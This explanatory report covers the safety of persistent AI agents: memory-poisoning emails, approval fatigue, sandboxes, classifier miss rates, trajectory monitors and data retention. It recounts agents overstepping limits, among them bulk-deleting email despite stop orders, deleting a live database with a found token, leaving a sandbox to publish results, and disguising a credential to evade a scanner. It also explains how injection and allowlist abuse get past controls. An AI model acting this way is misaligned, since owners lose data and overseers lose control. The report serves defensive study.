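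The memory attacks are more likely to carry over to other systems, because they need only an agent that reads outside text, saves some of it without approval, and uses it later. The emails from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* also worked on two other agent frameworks, NanoClaw and Hermes, where they succeeded completely in 80.4% and 82.1% of background cases with GPT-5.4. They were about as effective when Mem0, a searchable memory database, replaced the text files. The results with the Claude Code SDK come closest to a test of a commercial service, since Anthropic supplies both the model and the SDK.

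The researchers still ran all of these agents themselves. A hosted product may have filters, approval rules and memory settings that the test systems lacked, and newer models may resist the emails better. The owner of a hosted agent may also find attacks harder to detect, since a memory database is harder to read than OpenClaw's text files. To measure the risk, outside researchers would need a full record of what the agent stored and permission to send test emails to the product.

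## 2025 to mid-2026: from approving every step to sandboxes and automated checks

A false memory does less damage if the agent asks its owner for confirmation before it acts. Vendors of commercial agents relied on these requests throughout 2025. A request protects the owner only if she is there to read it, and vendors soon began to doubt, based on their own data, that people were reading them. They responded by restricting what an agent could access and by having a second model make many of the approval decisions.

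### Confirmations, watch mode and permission prompts

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent had its own virtual computer, on which it could browse websites, run code and read from connectors such as Gmail. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes several levels of supervision. OpenAI trained the model to ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase. For certain critical tasks, including sending email, the user had to supervise the agent actively in "watch mode". OpenAI also trained the model to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. The user could interrupt the agent, take over the browser or stop the task at any point.

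Coding agents asked for approval much more often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's own computer. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it could read files by default but asked before modifying anything or running most commands. The software around the model produced these prompts, so they appeared even when the model would not have asked. ChatGPT agent's confirmations depended on the model's training, and a model that follows an injected instruction may also fail to ask for confirmation.

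Both designs rely on someone being present to read each request and understand what it will do, but no one is present during a background run. Users of ChatGPT agent could already schedule a completed task to repeat, such as a report every Monday morning. A report needs no confirmation, but a scheduled task that sent an email would need someone to watch it.

Even a developer at a desk may not understand an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had explained too little, with at least six involving both. Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

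*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the user also has too many jobs. While trying to get their own work done, they have to grant permissions, check the agent's accuracy, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee the consequences.

### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, reports from usage data that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. It says approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows, appeared within weeks of launch. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%.

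Many users stopped answering approval prompts. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

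Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that the difference could also arise because experienced users set harder tasks that need more input.

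The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. These figures cover interactive sessions, in which a user could step in, and mostly concern software work, so they give little indication of how an agent with access to email behaves when it runs overnight.

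Agents built by other companies showed a similar pattern, with a human involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares may be lower.

### What an approval rate can show

A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A careful user would also approve 93% of requests if the other 7% were harmful. Someone who clicks without reading and occasionally hits the wrong button might have the same rate, so researchers need to know which requests were dangerous to tell the two apart.

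Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But they may reject a plan because they would do the work differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

A controlled study paid for by Anthropic gives better evidence. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked with Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

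The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. None of their own code or data was at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the study to justify turning most prompts off. Still, the fall within a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

People who don't write software did better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

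Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In a second group, a model handled the safe actions and referred the rest to the participant, who blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The model had referred all seven overreach actions, so participants had approved every one that went through. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. All three groups reported feeling in control.

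Approving an action beyond the task isn't always a mistake. Of the participants who judged every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful, but only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. Yan's study also used only 18 prompts, and each explained the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient. This may partly explain why his participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers, although the two studies used different people and kinds of harm.

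### Limiting files, network and credentials

A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests by letting the agent work freely within fixed limits. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in October 2025. The agent can read and write in the folder where the user started it, but it cannot change files elsewhere. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved sites. If the agent needs a site that isn't on the list, the proxy prompts the user to approve it.

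The operating system enforces these limits, so they also cover any program the agent starts, and they still apply if an attacker takes control of the model. Anthropic explains that the file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's secret keys, and one that could change any file could alter the system to regain network access.

The online version of Claude Code also keeps the real GitHub access token outside the sandbox, so someone who took over the agent would not find it. The agent has only a limited credential for the proxy, which checks that the agent is changing the right branch of the project and then attaches the real token to the request.

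In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts are more useful because they appear only when the agent tries to cross a sandbox boundary.

### Different limits for chat, coding and office work

By May 2026 Anthropic had three agent products and had isolated each one differently. The three were Claude Code, the chat service claude.ai, which can also run code, and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work.

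| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What it can damage there | Commands the user must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session | None |
| Claude Code | An operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | The project folder | Those that need to go beyond the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders that the user shares with it | None |

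Anthropic based the limits partly on what users are likely to understand. A developer can usually tell whether a command deletes files, but an office worker often can't, so asking for their approval would provide little protection. Cowork therefore uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's passwords stay outside it, and the agent receives a session token that has narrower access and can be revoked separately. Users can share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

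Stronger isolation makes a product less convenient. At first the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't explain the problem. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside, and now only the code that the agent runs stays inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, and treats them like any other software that a user installs. Companies also complained that the virtual machine blocked their security software from monitoring the agent, which leaves administrators able to retrieve logs afterwards but not to watch live.

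A sandbox gives even less protection when the agent acts through connectors. The joinery firm's payments happen on the bank's computers, so a sandbox that lets the agent use the bank connector cannot stop a wrong payment. Limits on payments have to come from the token's scope, the tools the connector offers, or a policy that software outside the model enforces, as in CaMeL.

### Failures of the boundaries

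Anthropic describes several cases in which data escaped or code ran despite these designs. In the most direct one, a developer downloaded someone else's project, and Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so a malicious project could use those settings to run code before any prompt appeared. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before processing the settings. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a related safeguard that prevents a project's own settings from turning on the modes that skip manual approval.

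In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to run a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the test 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A check based on the user's wishes had little basis for blocking the transfer, since the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions in the environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

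A list of approved destinations failed too. Cowork must be able to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on its list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed this because it checked only where the data was going. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests with the credential issued for that session, and it now regards approving a site as granting permission to use everything the site offers.

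### A second model that judges each action

Many useful actions have to cross a sandbox's limits. For these, Anthropic built an action classifier called auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a middle option between approving each action and skipping all checks. Many users had already chosen to skip them, and by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off.

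Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. The agent may read and search files without a check because doing so changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project folder without one, because developers can review and undo those edits. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, connector use and actions on files elsewhere on the computer. Users' "always allow" rules still apply, except those broad enough to let any program run.

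The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a mistaken one might lead the classifier to label a dangerous step as safe. It also removes the contents of files, web pages and connector results, which could contain instructions hidden by an attacker. A separate check scans these contents before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

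The classifier then decides whether the user has authorised the action. More than twenty rules describe what it should block, including destroying data, sending private data outside, weakening security settings and bypassing review. A request to "clean up my branches" does not count as permission to delete a whole group of them, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction to act. When the agent hands work to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment first, because the second agent would otherwise treat the assignment as the user's own request.

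To save time, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If it would block the action, it examines the same information again and reasons through the decision. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, normally without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask the user. If there is no screen for asking, the program ends the run.

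Cursor, which makes a code editor, designed its classifier differently, so that it can open files before it decides (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). It can therefore check what a script would do, but it may also read text that an attacker wrote. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak do not publish how many dangerous actions it misses.

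Because the classifier doesn't receive file contents, Anthropic acknowledges, it can't distinguish a job the agent looked up from one it invented if the user never mentioned the job. The joinery firm's account number would pose the same problem, since the classifier would receive the owner's standing instruction to prepare payments and the call to the bank connector, but not the email that supplied the number. If the supplier list were a file in the project folder, the agent could also change it without any check.

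### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. Anthropic measured how often its classifier missed dangerous actions using 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped and 1,000 invented attempts to send out data. It measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions using 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work.

| Test | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
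|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of going too far | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a general request to tidy up code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

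The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only about nine misses out of 52. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

Auto mode makes many more errors in harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation by Ji and colleagues (2026), tested it on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission, partly because it doesn't check edits inside the project. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary work. Still, the result suggests that brief instructions are a problem, and a persistent agent often works from a brief instruction that its owner saved weeks earlier.

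Anthropic's August 2026 results are better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands given to the 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 that the tester had approved and missed six that the tester had refused. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

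In another test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is limited evidence of the classifier's effect, because these attacks almost never worked on the models without it either. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding agent, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automated review. Willison (2026) has since linked to an account of someone breaking auto mode when it ran with Claude Opus 5.

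### Ten actions a day and a thousand

A miss rate means something different for an agent that acts all day. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that one action in a thousand would be harmful, though the true share could be far from this for any particular agent. Suppose also that the automated check has the error rates Anthropic gives, missing 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocking 0.4% of harmless ones.

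| In 30 days | 10 actions a day | 1,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 300 | 30,000 |
| Harmful actions, if 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Harmful actions that pass | 0.05 | 5.1 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 1.2 | 120 |

At the same classifier accuracy, the owner of the less active agent could expect one harmful action to get through about every 20 months, while the owner of the busier agent could expect about five a month. Given the confidence interval above, the busier agent's monthly figure could be anywhere from three to nine. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the classifier would miss one of the busier agent's harmful actions about every two months.

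The owner would probably not do better if she had to answer a thousand prompts a day herself. If she refused only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, she would approve 26 of the 30.

The calculation treats each action separately and uses rates from coding work. An agent might retry a blocked action in another form, which would let more actions pass. Some harm also comes from a series of steps that each look acceptable, which is the reason for trajectory monitoring.

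### Which actions still need a person

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

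The classifier's mistakes help explain this advice. It tends to misjudge what the user meant, which it has to infer but the user already knows. The user can correct the error later if the action can be undone, but not after a payment is sent or an archive is deleted, so a short interruption to confirm such actions is usually worthwhile.

Such interruptions may also be few. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes a thousand tool calls a day would ask its owner eight times. Claude produced the estimate from a sample in which nearly half the calls concerned software, where most changes can be reversed. An agent that mainly sends email would ask far more often.

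Adding prompts for everything else could make the important ones less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, referring more actions to the reviewer can let more harm through, and the safest share to refer is below 100%. This is a simulation, but the decline among Anthropic's testers fits its main assumption, that reviewers tire. Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026 against laws that would require human approval of every action. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, though the independent studies also give little support to requiring approval for everything.

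*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, proposes letting the agent take low-risk actions on its own, requiring approval for risky ones, and prohibiting some others entirely. The agent would also confirm the goal before starting and save checkpoints, so that the user wouldn't have to catch every mistake beforehand. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

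In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference, so software shouldn't automatically treat past approvals as permission for future actions. They also recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can reverse the action.

The joinery owner already approves the irreversible action herself when she releases the payments on her phone over breakfast. If the screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the fraudulent payment will look like all the others. If it also shows that the account number changed at 2:10 that morning because of an email, she has a reason to call the supplier.

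## February to November 2026: harm without an attacker, and the monitoring of whole runs

An agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to deceive it. In three cases from 2026, an agent trashed a researcher's email, deleted a company's live database, and published a result that its developers wanted to keep internal. After the unwanted publication, OpenAI began to review whole runs as well as single actions. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic were both extending these reviews across sessions, and their customers wanted to know who could read the records.

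### A mailbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was testing OpenClaw on a Mac mini. The agent could run commands that searched her email and moved messages to the trash. After it worked well on a small practice mailbox, she also gave it her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted on Willison's weblog).

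The agent started trashing old messages in bulk. Yue could follow its commands in a chat on her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capital letters. It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the program replaces earlier parts of a session with a shorter version when the session grows too long for the model's context window. Her real mailbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said her original instruction got lost in the process. That is plausible, but she hadn't ruled out the agent's working rules as a cause. OpenClaw loads these rules from text files, and someone suggested that hers included instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had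 already deleted every such line she could find, but thought she might have missed something.

Her messages were a poor way to stop the agent, because a chat message is only more text for the model and has no effect until the program passes it on and the model obeys. A stop button on the phone that ends the program would work without either step. Similarly, a mail connector that blocks unapproved deletions would still block them after compaction, because the rule isn't stored in the model's context.

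It is unclear how much mail Yue lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The entry relies on a single press article and dates from June, almost four months after the event.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that on 24 April 2026 one of the company's coding agents was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The agent ran in Cursor's code editor with Claude Opus 4.6.

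The agent found that some credentials didn't match and, without being asked, decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database. The agent looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, which left no time for anyone to intervene.

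Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. He complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both claims can be true, because the narrower tokens he describes limit which projects a token can reach, and he mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth connections. Still, a token restricted to the staging environment would have protected the live database.

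When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and may produce a merely plausible story. One rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, but the deletion didn't involve Git. A sensible developer would have applied the same caution to a database, but a list of forbidden commands will always leave some out.

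The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He believed Railway had stored the newer backups in the deleted volume and lost them with it. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

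People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway (2026) extended the delay to those requests after the incident. The delay helps whatever caused the mistake, whether a broad token, a missing rule or a bad guess by the model. Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message.

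### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal research model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had already used it to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had the model attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement to the training method.

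OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instructions instead. After trying for about an hour, it left its sandbox and opened a public pull request.

OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The mistake did little obvious harm, but the same mistake with a customer's files would also have been irreversible.

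Conflicting instructions were one cause. The contest rules were part of the task material, and OpenAI's restriction should have taken priority over them. The agent followed an instruction in something it read, which resembles indirect prompt injection without an attacker. But earlier models had the same instructions and gave up on the GitHub step when the sandbox stopped them. The new model kept looking for a way past the sandbox, and because it persisted, its misreading of the instructions led to a public disclosure.

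### Separate causes and separate remedies

The incidents call for different repairs, and some of them don't depend on a better model.

| Cause | Example | A control outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction lost from context | Yue's request to wait for approval | A connector that won't delete without approval |
| Conflicting instructions | Slack in the task, GitHub in the contest rules | One approved destination for results |
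| Excess access | A token for web domains that could delete a database | Narrow tokens, and deletions that the user can undo |
| Persistence towards a goal | Repeated attempts to leave the sandbox | A monitor that can pause the run |

OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them on this skill kept their behaviour closer to what the user wanted. A perfect memory wouldn't have saved Crane's database, however, because the fault was in the token's permissions, which should never have allowed deletion.

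Persistence is harder to remove because people also want it in these agents. An agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use overnight. Persistence had more serious consequences in a test incident outside consumer products, the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal model trained to be highly persistent, according to Assodigitale's *OpenAI testa la modalità «Persistent» per l'agente di coding Codex* (2026).

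These incidents show how agents can fail, but they can't be used to calculate how often such harm occurs. Yue, Crane and OpenAI all chose to make their experiences public. Someone who loses a few unimportant emails may never notice, and a company that loses customer data may prefer to keep quiet. The number of runs that ended without harm is also unknown.

### Harm that lies in the sequence

Most earlier controls checked one action at a time. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that this isn't enough for a model that works for hours, days or weeks, because every step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome the user would have refused.

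Its main example comes from another task given to the same research model. When the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, it tried to retrieve them, although they were private. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer detected it. It had treated the refusal as a technical obstacle, although the scanner was there to stop such attempts.

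A milder version could happen at the joinery firm. Suppose its bank connector refuses any single payment above a set limit unless the owner approves it. The agent tries to pay an invoice for one and a half times the limit, and when the connector refuses, it prepares two smaller payments instead. Each is within the limit, and both go to a real supplier for a real debt. Only someone who looks at the refused payment together with the two that followed can tell that the agent has got around the owner's rule.

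OpenAI therefore wants a safety system to assess what outcome the sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. Judging purpose can be difficult, but it was easy in the credential case because the model wrote, both to the user and in its recorded reasoning, that it was trying to avoid the scanner. A model that left no such explanation would be harder to catch. Anthropic's action classifier, by contrast, never receives the agent's explanations.

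### How OpenAI's monitor works

OpenAI paused internal use of the research model after these incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model had done in a session. It also built a monitor that reviews each run while it is in progress.

The monitor checks the actions so far as a whole for signs that the model is bypassing a limit set by the user or a safety boundary. If it finds a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and decides whether to let the work continue. A false alarm therefore delays the job but doesn't end it.

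To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. Three examples give an idea of what it means by that:

- The model started a second Codex session with the approval checks switched off, though it could have done the work with them on.
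- While looking for a missing resource, it logged in to other machines that belonged to its user and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter machines that belonged to other employees.
- It issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out.

The last two did little damage partly by luck. If the other employees' machines had been open, or the command had run, OpenAI might have rated them differently.

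The company didn't publish the number of replays, the share of bad actions the monitor caught, or how often the monitor paused harmless work. Replays are also an imperfect test, because when nothing goes wrong in one, the safeguard may have worked or the model may have behaved differently the second time.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI is reporting on its own model and would know only about attempts that its monitor or staff noticed. It also says the first version of the system was deliberately conservative and that it has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

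Other results suggest that a monitor can review a whole run and still miss harm. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the trajectory monitor AgentDoG against poisoned memories, it missed most of the attacks on OpenClaw. That result may not apply to OpenAI's monitor, because those attacks looked like ordinary note-taking, whereas OpenAI's monitor looks for a model pushing against a limit.

A paused run also has to wait for its owner, just as it would at an approval prompt. If most pauses are false alarms, she may start pressing "continue" without reading.

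### Codex trials without a stopping point

A month after OpenAI described these problems, there were signs that it was testing longer runs in Codex. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* reported in August 2026 that WIRED had found code for an unreleased "Persistent mode" in the public files of Codex's command-line version. In this mode, the agent would work until the user put it to sleep. Users would select the mode in the menu that controls how much computing effort the model spends on a task.

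A further feature, called "Proactivity", would have the agent create follow-up tasks for itself after finishing a task, based on earlier interactions and what it knows about the user. The agent could also message the user unprompted, though its instructions are to do so rarely. According to Assodigitale, the mode doesn't expand the agent's permissions, and any change outside the user's own system still needs approval.

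An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the tests to WIRED. Infobae's *Los humanos no son necesarios con esta IA de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had no immediate plans to release the mode. Code in a public repository shows what developers are trying, but it may never reach customers in that form.

The approval rule would be stronger if software enforced it, because an agent might lose a written instruction during a long run, as Yue believes hers did. Follow-up tasks that an agent assigns itself would also make monitoring harder. A monitor can compare an agent's actions with a user's request, but no user requested these tasks, so the monitor would have to decide whether the user would have wanted them.

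### Monitoring across sessions

A monitor that starts afresh with each run can also miss harm that develops across several runs. At the joinery firm, one run saves the account number and a different run prepares the payment. Attackers can deliberately spread their work across runs in the same way. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic described in September 2026. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

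Stolen customer accounts are a related problem. A thief using a company's key may send requests that look ordinary individually, so the provider has to compare them with the company's usual traffic, which someone must have stored. But many banks, hospitals and law firms had bought AI services with zero data retention, where the provider checks each prompt and response and then discards them.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors didn't follow. Regulated companies objected because they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive material, according to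 Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). They accepted that somebody should review suspicious activity, but many wanted the reviewer to be "one of their own", as Anthropic put it in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

OpenAI responded first, previewing Private Safety Processing in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's existing checks examined each interaction separately, and that the new system would look for patterns across related interactions, such as an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

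Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September and opened a public beta on 23 November. The 30-day rule remains, but the customer now keeps the records in its own cloud storage. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the records from time to time. When the software finds a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case for the customer's security team.

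| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prompts and responses are | On the customer's systems, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer |
| What examines the content | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case with the type of harm, its status and the numbers of the flagged transcripts |
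| What the provider's staff receive | The category and severity of the alert | An alert and data about the monitoring, without prompts or responses |

The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, because the law requires it to report such material.

In both systems the customer has to investigate. A large bank has staff for this, but a smaller company may get alerts that nobody has time to read. The arrangement is also weak if the customer is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against an account, but its staff can't check the content unless the customer shares it.

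It isn't entirely clear what the customer's investigators can read under Anthropic's system. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, says the safety records are stored in a protected format that the customer's team can't read directly. If both are right, a company needs to keep its own readable log of what its agents did and match it to the transcript numbers in the Safety Case.

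Persistent agents may also fall outside the privacy terms. Exame reports that the terms cover requests made through Anthropic's basic programming interface but don't automatically cover data stored by other features, including sessions in Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents. A business that moves an agent to that service should check again where its records are stored.

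Individuals don't get either system. When Anthropic announced its safeguards, the June retention rule stayed in force for non-enterprise customers using its Mythos-class models, according to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*. The design reflects the wishes of more than 100 customers Anthropic consulted, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and the largest US banks.

OpenAI published no detection rate with its preview, and the reports on Anthropic's beta contain none. The length of history each system covers also matters. Anthropic argued that it had to keep data for a meaningful period but didn't explain why it chose 30 days, and as of September it hadn't disclosed how much traffic its monitor analyzes at once. If the joinery agent saved a false account number in March and used it to pay the supplier in June, a 30-day record would no longer contain the email that led to the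 payment.

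## 2025 to December 2026: are chat, coding and background tools becoming one?

The owner of the joinery firm might use three tools from the same company: a chat assistant for questions, a coding agent for the firm's website, and a persistent agent that works overnight. If these are becoming one tool, the overnight agent may also have access to whatever she lets the chat assistant read or remember.

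Shivam argued in October 2026 that companies are replacing separate tools for writing, research and coding with agents that do many jobs. The examples came from three rivals, so they partly show that rival products have become similar. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* lists features that OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Duet share, such as a cloud computer and approval steps for sensitive actions. These similarities don't affect the owner's permissions, because Meta can't use a connection she made in ChatGPT. Whether any one company's tools are merging matters more to her.

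They could merge in four ways, and a product may pass one of these tests and fail another:

- **One agent.** The same model and harness answer questions, write code and work in the background.
- **One set of connectors and permissions.** A service that the user connects in one tool works in the others, and disconnecting it once cuts them all off.
- **One memory.** What the user tells one tool is available to the others, and so is any correction.
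- **One interface.** The user reaches everything in one app and doesn't have to choose a tool first.

### Launches and retirements

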